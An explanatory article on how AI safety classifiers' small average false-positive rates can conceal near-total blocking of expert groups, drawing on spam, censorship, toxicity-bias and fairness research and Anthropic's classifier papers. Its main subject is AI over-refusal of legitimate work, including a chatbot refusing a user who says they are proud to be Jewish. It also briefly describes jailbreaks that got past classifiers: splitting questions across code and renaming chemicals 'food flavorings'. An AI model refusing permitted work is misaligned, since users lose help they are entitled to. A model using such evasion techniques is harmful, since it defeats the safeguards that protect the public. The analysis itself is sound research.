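# How AI Safeguard Errors Concentrate on Expert and Heavy Users

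## How a low average error rate can hide near-certain errors for one group

Large AI models can now help with work that is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer networks or altering a virus, so companies that offer these models to the public use automated filters to block such requests. The filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Developers usually report how often they block harmless requests as a single percentage of all traffic. This figure is often small, sometimes a few in ten thousand.

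The same low average error rate can describe two very different situations. In one, every user is wrongly blocked once in several thousand requests and barely notices. In the other, most users are never wrongly blocked, but virologists, engineers who train AI models, and penetration testers (people whom a company pays to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses) get no usable answer to most of their work questions. Engineers who built spam filters and network intrusion alarms ran into this problem long before chatbots existed, and much of the arithmetic comes from their field.

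### What a safety classifier does and what counts as its error

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model. It reads the user's request, the model's answer or the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer), scores how dangerous the exchange looks, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold set by the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a two-stage version for cybersecurity. A probe reads the activations on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the exchange goes ahead.

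This design already treats users unequally. A request for a recipe almost never reaches the second stage, while nearly every question from a security analyst does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe sends 0.2% of an ordinary user's harmless requests and 95% of an analyst's to the second stage, which wrongly blocks one in ten of them. The ordinary user loses 0.02% of harmless requests and the analyst loses 9.5%, even though the second stage has the same error rate for both.

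When a safeguard blocks a request, some systems return a refusal. Others use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback that sends flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is weaker in biology.

A block is a false positive when the developer's own policy means to allow the request. The September system card uses the term in that sense, for "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Everything therefore depends on what the policy means to allow, and for cybersecurity Anthropic has published the list. It sorts requests into four categories:

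- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data;
- high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, writing exploits and moving from one compromised machine to the next;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems;
- benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

"Dual-use" means useful for both protection and harm. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals carry out the high-risk activities as part of their daily work, but it expects Fable 5 to block these activities until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

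The classifier is working as designed when it blocks a penetration tester who asks Fable 5 for an exploit against a client's server, even if the client has given written permission. The block doesn't count as a false positive, but the tester still doesn't get the exploit. This section uses the wider term "block of legitimate work" for any block of a harmless request from a user with a proper purpose, whether or not the developer intended the block.

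A group's false-positive rate can be much lower than the share of its legitimate work that is blocked. Suppose a security firm sends 1,000 legitimate requests, 800 for exploit work that the policy forbids and 200 for defensive work that it allows. The classifier blocks all 800 and, by mistake, 10 of the 200. The firm's false-positive rate is 5% (10 of 200), but the classifier blocks 81% of its legitimate requests (810 of 1,000). The developer could reduce the false-positive rate to zero by also forbidding the kind of request that was blocked by mistake, but that wouldn't unblock any of the firm's requests.

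Some real policies divide a profession in this way. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic's reason is that attackers, who seldom have the source code, are the more common users of binary analysis. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that some people have innocuous reasons for the same request, but the false-positive rate doesn't include the times those people are blocked.

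Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip past. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These blocks fall between intended blocks and plain mistakes, and Anthropic's published posts don't classify them consistently. In its cybersecurity post, Anthropic counts them as false positives, although it chose the margin's width. In its biology post, it says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then describes the result as a high number of false positives. Anyone comparing two published rates first has to find out which requests each developer counted as wrongly blocked.

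### The average as a weighted sum

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), a paper on tuning filters of this kind, gives the standard definition. The benign pass rate is the probability that the filter lets through a harmless request drawn at random from some distribution of requests, and the false-positive rate is one minus that probability. A filter therefore has an error rate only for a particular mix of requests, and that rate can change when the mix does, even if the filter stays the same.

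Now split the harmless requests into groups, for instance by the user's profession. Write *w* for a group's share of all harmless requests and *e* for the error rate within that group, its subgroup rate. The aggregate rate *E*, the rate over all traffic together, is the sum of the products:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The formula works for both false positives and blocks of legitimate work, as long as every term uses the same definition. In an invented example, 5,000 of 1,000,000 harmless requests come from biologists. The classifier blocks 90% of the biologists' requests and 0.05% of the rest.

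| Group | Harmless requests | Share blocked | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 0.05% | about 498 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | about 0.5% | about 4,998 |

The developer in the example can truthfully announce that 99.5% of harmless requests go through, even though biologists, who send one request in 200, receive about 90% of the errors. Ordinary users have a tenth of the average error rate, and biologists have 180 times the average.

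The aggregate error rate also changes with the mix of users, even when the safeguard works no better or worse for any of them. If the biologists' share of requests doubles to 1%, the aggregate rises to about 0.95%. If four in five biologists stop using the product, it falls to 0.14%, and a developer who watched only the aggregate would mistake the loss of its worst-served customers for a large improvement.

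How bad can things be for one group, given only the aggregate? None of the terms in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For every group, then, *w* × *e* is at most *E*, which gives a ceiling on the subgroup rate:

e ≤ E / w

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests, a group that sends a fifth of those requests can have an error rate of at most 0.25%. The maximum rises to 5% for a group that sends 1% of them, and to 100% for a group that sends 0.05%. The classifier could block every harmless request from this last group and still have an aggregate error rate of 0.05%, provided that it never wrongly blocked anyone else.

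A low average error rate is thus solid evidence about large groups, and a developer can rightly cite it to show that the typical user is rarely blocked by mistake. It is no evidence about very small groups. For example, *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) puts the share of good emails that Gmail sends to the spam folder at 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If all of those errors fell on one type of legitimate mail that made up one in 2,000 good messages, every message of that type would go to spam and the average would still be 0.05%. The figure is not evidence that this happens to any sender, but it doesn't rule it out.

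The same reasoning applies to the best-known number about Fable 5. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Up to nearly 5% of all sessions could therefore come from people whom the safeguards stop every time. The announcement also says that Fable 5 passes most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which is compatible with the low average. *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance*, a commentary from the analyst firm Constellation Research, objects that the average leaves out whose work the blocks interrupt. It lists security researchers, chip designers and AI laboratories among the users with little traffic and much at stake. The objection is arithmetically sound, but the commentary does not give the trigger rates for these groups.

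One of the cleanest measurements of errors concentrating on small groups comes from research on internet censorship. In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) took the position of a censor trying to block Tor, a network that hides whom its users are communicating with. Tor can disguise its traffic as random bytes. The researchers recorded about 54 million ordinary connections on a university's wireless network over two weeks and tested an existing type of detector for this disguised traffic on them. The best general version wrongly flagged 3% of the connections overall. Each connection goes to a port number, which roughly indicates the type of service. The detector flagged 9% of connections to ports that had not appeared in its training data and 13% of connections to ports outside the thousand busiest, more than four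 times the overall rate. Wails and colleagues add that rarely used services may be critical, so blocking them could do serious harm.

The errors depended on resemblance to the detector's target as well as on rarity. When the researchers trained a different detector to find a Tor disguise that uses genuine encrypted web connections, the pattern reversed. Ordinary web traffic now resembled the target and was misclassified instead, while the rare services had lower false positive rates than average. Small groups are therefore harmed when they are the ones that resemble the target.

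Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found the same thing in text. The audit tested a commercial filter that flags fraud and bullying on platforms with young users, using 1,153 harmless messages, all synthetic and most of them deliberately difficult. The filter flagged 18, or 1.6%. Ten of those were among the 171 messages that kept most of the wording of a harmful message but dropped the harmful element, a rate of 5.8%. The other eight were among 624 legitimate messages on the same topics. The filter sometimes flagged messages that read like fraud, but not those that merely discussed it. It flagged no warnings, educational texts, accounts of past incidents or unrelated everyday chat, though with only 99 everyday messages, the true rate for that group could still be as high as about 4%.

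A test set fixes the weights in the formula. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a filtering method called HERALD lets through between 98.6% and 98.9% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the language model it is used with. That average gives equal weight to seven standard collections, including everyday instructions, school mathematics, programming tasks and exam questions. With one of the models, Mistral-7B, the average error rate is 1.4%, but the method wrongly flags 6.1% of the everyday instructions and none of the mathematics or programming prompts. The result is encouraging for the prompts tested, but none of the seven collections is a sample of what a virologist or a penetration tester asks in a working week, so the error rates for those two professions remain unknown.

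### What a flag is worth as evidence

The arithmetic so far has covered only harmless requests. A developer, or a reviewer who looks into flagged accounts, wants to know how likely a flagged request is to be malicious. The share of flagged requests that are malicious is the classifier's precision. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are malicious.

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so much more common that the test gives about 100 false positives for every true one. Most people guess that the patient is very probably ill because they overlook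 how rare the disease is.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let *r* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches) and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a data set of fraudulent websites, gives the formula in this form and points out that a fixed classifier's precision changes with the base rate, even though its detection rate and false-positive rate do not. A developer who measures *d* and *f* on a test set that is half malicious can therefore get high precision on that set but precision too low to be useful in practice. The Tor detector in the study by Wails and colleagues had a precision of 97% when half of the connections were disguised Tor traffic, but only 3% when there was one disguised connection per thousand ordinary ones. In Tuzhykov's audit, precision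 for messages that tried to manipulate the reader into giving up access or information was 95.7% on a balanced test set, and the guaranteed minimum fell to 8.3% when Tuzhykov assumed that one message in a hundred was harmful.

For AI misuse, the base rate is presumably far lower than one in a hundred. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it will probably catch the one malicious request, but it will also block about 500 of the 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 of the requests it flags is malicious.

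The classifier is still useful, as Bayes' rule shows when written in terms of odds. The odds that a request is malicious after a flag equal the odds before the flag multiplied by *d* / *f*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.005, so a flag multiplies the odds by 190. Malicious requests are so rare that a flagged request is still probably benign, but the classifier has greatly reduced the number of requests to search for malicious ones.

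Suppose that in a group of specialists whose field also interests attackers, 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, a hundred times the earlier base rate. The classifier still catches 95% of the malicious requests, but it also blocks 90% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a flag, which raises the chance of malice only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 947. A flag in this group is less likely to be correct than a flag in general traffic, despite the much higher base rate.

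A ratio so near 1 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the expert from the attacker, which may be because they use the same words. Anthropic's biology post points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Capable attackers exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Better training can help the classifier distinguish the two to some extent, because some requests differ in subtle ways. When the texts are identical, no classifier that reads only the text can separate them at any threshold. Separating them requires knowing who is asking and what authorisation they have.

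Whether blocking the specialists is a mistake depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrong block. In the invented example, general traffic has about 526 harmless requests for each malicious one among those the classifier flags, and about two million among those it doesn't. A developer who thinks one missed attack is as bad as 1,000, 10,000 or a million wrong blocks should therefore block the flagged requests and answer the rest. Among the specialists' requests, the corresponding numbers are about 946 and 1,998, so the classifier affects the right decision only if the developer's figure falls in the narrow range between them. A developer with a lower figure should answer everything the specialists ask, even when it is flagged, and one with a higher figure should refuse the whole subject, even when a request isn't flagged.

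On this view, Anthropic made the consistent choice when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. The company's stated reason was that misuse could be catastrophic, and it could not yet tell its users apart. A fallback to another capable model strengthens the case because it makes each wrong block less harmful. But this reasoning justifies the block as a ban on a subject, and the low error rate on everyone else's requests adds nothing to that justification.

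Repeated flags make matters worse for the specialist. A reviewer who knows only the figures for general traffic and sees three flags on one account might treat the flags as independent, multiply the odds of malice by 190 for each one, and conclude that the account holder is almost 99% likely to be malicious. If the account belongs to one of the specialists, the correct multiplier for all three flags together is less than 1.2, and the chance of malice is still about 1 in 850. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of alarms on company networks, explains that with so few hackers among the users, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the system pointless. It proposes waiting before responding. Waiting for more signals helps when false alarms are random, but not when a user's ordinary work sets off the alarm each time.

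### Requests, sessions and users

Published rates for AI safeguards use at least three denominators: requests, sessions (whole conversations or working sittings), and users or organisations. Converting a rate from one denominator to another requires knowing how the blocks cluster. Suppose 1,000 users each hold ten sessions of ten requests, for 100,000 requests in all, and the classifier wrongly blocks 100 of those requests.

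| Share affected | 100 blocks on 100 different users | 100 blocks on one user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sessions | 1% | 0.1% |
| Users | 10% | 0.1% |

The rate per request is the same in both columns, but the rates per session and per user are far lower in the right-hand column, where one person had every request blocked. They are lower because a second block on the same session or person doesn't raise them. In real traffic, users also differ greatly in how many requests they send, so a rate per request mostly reflects the heaviest users, while a rate per user gives each of them the same weight as someone who opens the product once a month.

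The same error rate can also mean very different numbers of errors, depending on the unit the detector judges. Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, with about ten records to each event. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten false alarms a day if the detector judges records and one a day if it judges events. Wails and colleagues found that the choice of unit can determine whether detection works at all. Their detectors made too many errors on single connections to be practical for a censor, but when they combined the evidence for each destination, the false positives disappeared after at most 38 connections.

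Fallback also makes block counts harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation in the company's own apps stays on the weaker model after a block until the user switches back. One blocked request early in a long session can therefore move dozens of later requests to the weaker model, yet it counts as a single block. If the user switches back, the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, adding blocks without a new question. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so the text that triggered the block may not be something the user typed.

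At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard that silently made answers less effective when people used the model to develop rival frontier models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original system card's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic deserves credit for stating the concentration, but the estimate omits those organisations' share of traffic, which outsiders need to bound how often the safeguard affects them. It could affect up to 3% of their requests if they are heavy users who send 1% of all traffic, up to 30% if they send 0.1%, and up to 100% if they send only 0.03%.

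The estimate also includes justified interventions, so it is not a false-positive rate. And it applies to a design that Anthropic later changed. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

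## Toxicity filters and African American English: an early case of subgroup testing

Without error rates for separate groups, an outsider can calculate only how bad a group's rate might be. Researchers studying filters for abusive comments could measure these rates in the late 2010s because they had large collections of comments that human raters had already marked as abusive or harmless. They could sort the comments by the words or dialect in them and count how many harmless comments a filter flagged in each group.

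### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined a filter trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. Early versions of the filter gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments.

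A random sample of comments contains too few of these words to measure the problem well, so the team wrote sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). They filled the gaps with about 50 identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences. Only the term changes within a template, so any difference in the false-positive rate between terms is due to the term.

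The paper plots the rate for each term and measures the spread by adding up the absolute differences between each term's rate and the overall rate. The original filter scored 74.13, where zero would mean the same rate for every term. Each term can add at most 1 per run, so the total presumably covers all ten training runs, which would make the average gap roughly 15 percentage points.

The remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. The total fell to 52.94, or between 10 and 11 points per term. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, with a total of 77.72. The filter's score on ordinary comments, where 1 is perfect, went from 0.960 to 0.959 after the remedy, so an engineer watching only that score would have missed both the fault and the partial repair.

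### African American English on Twitter

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied the dialect a comment was written in, whereas Dixon and colleagues had studied whom a comment was about. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. The researchers estimated the dialect of each tweet in two widely used collections from its vocabulary. They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its errors on tweets they had not used for training. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose vocabulary is typical of white Americans.

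| Training collection and label | AAE | White-aligned | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 17.9% |
| 100,000 tweets, wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Its accuracy on AAE tweets could be high despite the false positives because raters had marked nearly all the AAE tweets in that collection as offensive, and the classifier usually agreed with them. By the ceiling from the previous section, at most about one AAE tweet in eight was non-offensive, since 46.3% of the non-offensive ones were wrongly flagged and errors made up only 5.7% of all AAE tweets. A group can therefore have a high false-positive rate even when the classifier's overall accuracy for that group is high.

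The 46.3% is hard to interpret because "non-offensive" here includes tweets that raters had labeled as hate speech, a separate category that makes up about a quarter of the non-offensive tweets in the collection. Some of the errors therefore involve confusing two kinds of abuse. Such tweets are a much smaller share of the second collection, where the rate for AAE is still almost six times the white-aligned rate.

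Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a smaller collection from users who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. These comparisons show bias only if tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other, an assumption the paper states openly. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same direction of bias in classifiers trained on five different Twitter collections.

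### How a harmless sentence gets a high score

The trouble starts with data collection. Abuse is rare, so the smaller Twitter collection came from a search for tweets using 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. The search found plenty of abuse, but also friendly messages that contained the same words.

Raters then judge each text without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Sap and colleagues tested the effect of this by asking crowd workers about 1,351 tweets. When the workers saw only the text, they judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that the labels depend on context the classifier never gets, but it doesn't establish which ratings were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some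 may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The raters' own views matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites work in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

If raters wrongly mark a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier agrees, the result counts as a correct detection. The published false-positive rates may therefore be too low. An AI developer's false-positive rate similarly leaves out harmless requests that are blocked because the developer's policy forbids them.

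Training turns these labels into weights on words. In a simple model trained on the larger collection, the two words that counted most towards "hateful" were forms of a slur that many AAE speakers use among themselves in a friendly way. Removing tweets with those words nearly eliminated the link between AAE and the "hateful" label. But the link with "abusive" became slightly stronger, so deleting one or two words from a blocklist wouldn't have solved the problem.

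A classifier can learn from enough harmless examples that a rude word is often harmless. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors that classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. Training data contain many examples of harmless swearing because everybody swears for emphasis, but fewer of reclaimed slurs because only certain communities use them with affection.

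### Measures that a good average cannot hide

Comparing groups at a single score threshold can mislead, because the result may change at another threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore bases its measures on AUC, the "area under the curve", which needs no threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 when every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 when the scores are no better than chance.

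Two of their measures matter most here. Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments within the group. Background-positive subgroup-negative AUC, or BPSN AUC, compares harmless comments from the group with toxic comments from everyone else (the "background"). It falls when the group's harmless comments score as high as the background's toxic ones. A third measure compares the group's toxic comments with harmless background comments to find groups whose toxic comments the classifier tends to miss.

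Here is an invented test set in which 110 of 11,010 comments mention some group.

| Comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no mention of the group | 9,900 | 0.1 |
| Harmless, mentioning the group | 100 | 0.7 |
| Toxic, no mention of the group | 1,000 | 0.6 for half, 0.8 for half |
| Toxic, mentioning the group | 10 | 0.9 |

The 10,000 harmless and 1,010 toxic comments make 10.1 million pairs. The classifier gets a pair wrong only when it combines a harmless comment about the group, which scores 0.7, with one of the 500 toxic comments that score 0.6. That happens in 50,000 pairs, so the overall AUC is 0.995. Subgroup AUC is 1, because harmless comments about the group score 0.7 and toxic ones score 0.9. BPSN AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

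At a threshold of 0.5, this filter catches all the abuse but also flags every harmless comment about the group, yet its overall false-positive rate is 1%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 stops the filter from flagging those comments but lets through 500 toxic ones. Using 0.8 for comments about the group and 0.5 for all others would remove every error.

The pattern in the example also occurred in Perspective, Jigsaw's public tool for scoring comments. In its first version, the word "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, meaning that harmless sentences with that word scored as more toxic than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. A later version, trained with added harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91 for the word. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones, where the team had added the most examples, and groups for which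 it had added none, such as Black and Asian people, did not benefit.

Developers of AI safeguards can use the two measures to see which remedy could work. If biologists' harmless requests score high but malicious requests in their field score higher, a separate threshold for biologists would help. If subgroup AUC is near 0.5, every threshold either blocks the biologists or lets the attackers through.

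### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Making a filter fair by giving it the same error rates for everyone is hard, as a dispute over criminal justice showed. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct and that the equal reliability led to the unequal error rates.

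Her identity is Bayes' rule from the previous section in another arrangement. With *r* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (one minus the false-negative rate) and *f* for the false-positive rate:

f = r / (1 − r) × (1 − precision) / precision × d

This holds because true detections make up a share *r* × *d* of the group, and there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms for each one. Dividing those false alarms by the harmless share of the group, 1 − *r*, gives the false-positive rate.

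If a filter has the same precision and detection rate for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it catches nothing or has no false positives. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision and detection rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

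*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions. A given score must correspond to the same probability in both groups, harmless people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must the people the tool is looking for. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is approximately true.

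The effect could be very large for professions. In the earlier invented example, malicious requests were a hundred times as common among specialists as in general traffic. The classifier blocked 0.5% of harmless requests in general traffic. For a flag to be equally reliable in both groups, it would have to block about 50% of the specialists' harmless requests. If it blocked 0.5% of them, about one in six flagged specialist requests would be malicious, compared with about one in 500 in general traffic.

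A much higher false-positive rate for specialists therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is badly built. A developer can defend it by saying that the classifier blocks both groups on the same strength of evidence. But this defence doesn't fully cover the earlier example, where the classifier blocked 90% of the specialists' harmless requests, because the identity shows that equal precision would require only 50%. The developer also needs evidence that the specialists' base rate really is a hundred times higher, since the defence depends on that number.

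### Newer filters, tested by dialect, identity and language

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the gaps persist in some filters, have disappeared in others, and sometimes consist of missed abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they still relied heavily on identity terms. They tended to flag dialects, reclaimed words and replies arguing against hate speech, and to miss coded hate that names no group.

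*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the increases, because the rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. The rate also hardly changed when typing errors shifted the text's internal representation as much as the dialects did.

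OpenAI's moderation service did much better by this measure. It flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts in standard English and no significantly larger share in any dialect. It was also lenient, catching only 30% of toxic prompts in standard English and about 3 percentage points fewer in AAE.

Kim and colleagues then retrained the open filter's underlying model on standard English alone. Its accuracy averaged 95% but was 68% for the worst-served group. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the average gap in false-positive rates shrank to about 0.1 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the training and test prompts came from the same machine translator, and real speakers vary more than its output does.

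Guard models, which are safety classifiers for chatbots, show a different pattern across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested three of them in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes a slur to condemn it. Depending on the language, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 20% to 31% of these sentences and PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69%, differences no larger than chance would produce. Qwen3Guard varied much more in how much implicit hate it missed, which was 9% in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written with Latin letters.

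That Hindi text also had the lowest false-positive rate of any language for all three guard models, because they flagged less of everything in it. A report limited to false positives would have made the language the models handled worst look the best treated. The study has limits, since its authors all have ties to a company that sells moderation technology and the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots rather than to spot hate speech.

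Ranking professions by error rate can mislead, because measured rates differ by chance even when the true rates are the same. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the tester has 100 cases from each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

A chatbot can have the same fault without a separate filter. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. One of them, the older Llama-3.1-8B, refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in one collection, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones, so such refusals are not always necessary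 for safety.

### From dialect to profession

Filters can wrongly flag a virologist and a speaker of AAE for the same reasons. Both use words that the training data associate with harm, and both groups contribute few of the harmless examples. Errors on either group also barely affect the average error rate. AI developers can also use the easiest remedy from the toxicity research, which is to add harmless examples from the affected group.

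The comparison with expert users is limited because a filter should ignore dialect but not subject matter. Putting a sentence into another dialect doesn't change its meaning, so an ideal filter would give both versions the same score, and Kim and colleagues could build their test on that principle. Nobody can build such a pair for a question about making a virus spread more easily, because removing the virus changes the question. A correct answer could also help an attacker, no matter who asked for it. A filter may be right to score virology higher than cookery, and the dispute is over how much higher.

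Identity terms carry some information about abuse, largely because people who attack a group have to mention it. Of the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. Jigsaw still treated the extra flags on comments with identity terms as a fault, since the rest of the sentence usually shows whether the writer is gay or hates gay people.

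With dual-use requests, the rest of the text may not show that the request is harmless, so the filter would need to know who is asking. Sap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reclaimed slurs, which are friendly or hostile depending on the speaker. But telling raters that a tweet is in African American English does little harm even if the guess is wrong, while a filter that relaxes for anyone who claims to be a virologist gives attackers a reason to make the same claim.

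## Constitutional Classifiers: what an average rate of 0.38% or 0.05% measures

Constitutional Classifiers are filters Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To build them, Anthropic had to decide how much more dangerous chemistry is than everyday subjects such as cooking. Its two papers on the filters, from January 2025 and January 2026, report headline error rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, respectively. The first paper also reports rates as high as 26% for chemistry questions.

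### From a written list to a filter

The constitution is a list, in ordinary English, of what the filter should block and what it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. It forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about getting around export controls. It allows topics such as common medicines, cooking, batteries and high-school laboratory work.

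A language model without safety training writes many sample requests and answers for the entries on the list. The researchers expand this set by translating the samples, paraphrasing them and recasting them as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They add harmless requests from contractors and train two classifiers on the result. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

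The training data probably contained few harmless examples like a research chemist's questions, because the allowed list is mostly school, household and industrial chemistry. Sharma and colleagues also left out harmless examples from an automated attack program, because these resembled forbidden requests so closely that they made the data noisy. A chemist's legitimate questions may resemble forbidden ones just as closely.

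The thresholds were chosen to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within certain limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5% on multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. There was no separate limit for chemistry.

The filter also blocks some requests that have nothing to do with weapons. Attackers use codes to hide harmful answers, so Sharma and colleagues trained the filter to stop any attempt to teach the model a cipher. A teacher who invents a cipher for a class puzzle may therefore hit a block that the developer intended.

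### The two-stage successor

Attackers found ways past the pair of classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden question across computer code. Others told the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that didn't have the question as input. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This took 50% more compute, so they put a check that uses less compute in front of it.

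The first check is a linear probe, which takes little extra compute because it is a weighted sum of activations that the main model produces anyway. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, as in the cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the language model. In a month of traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so about one in 110 of those that reached the second stage would have ended in a refusal.

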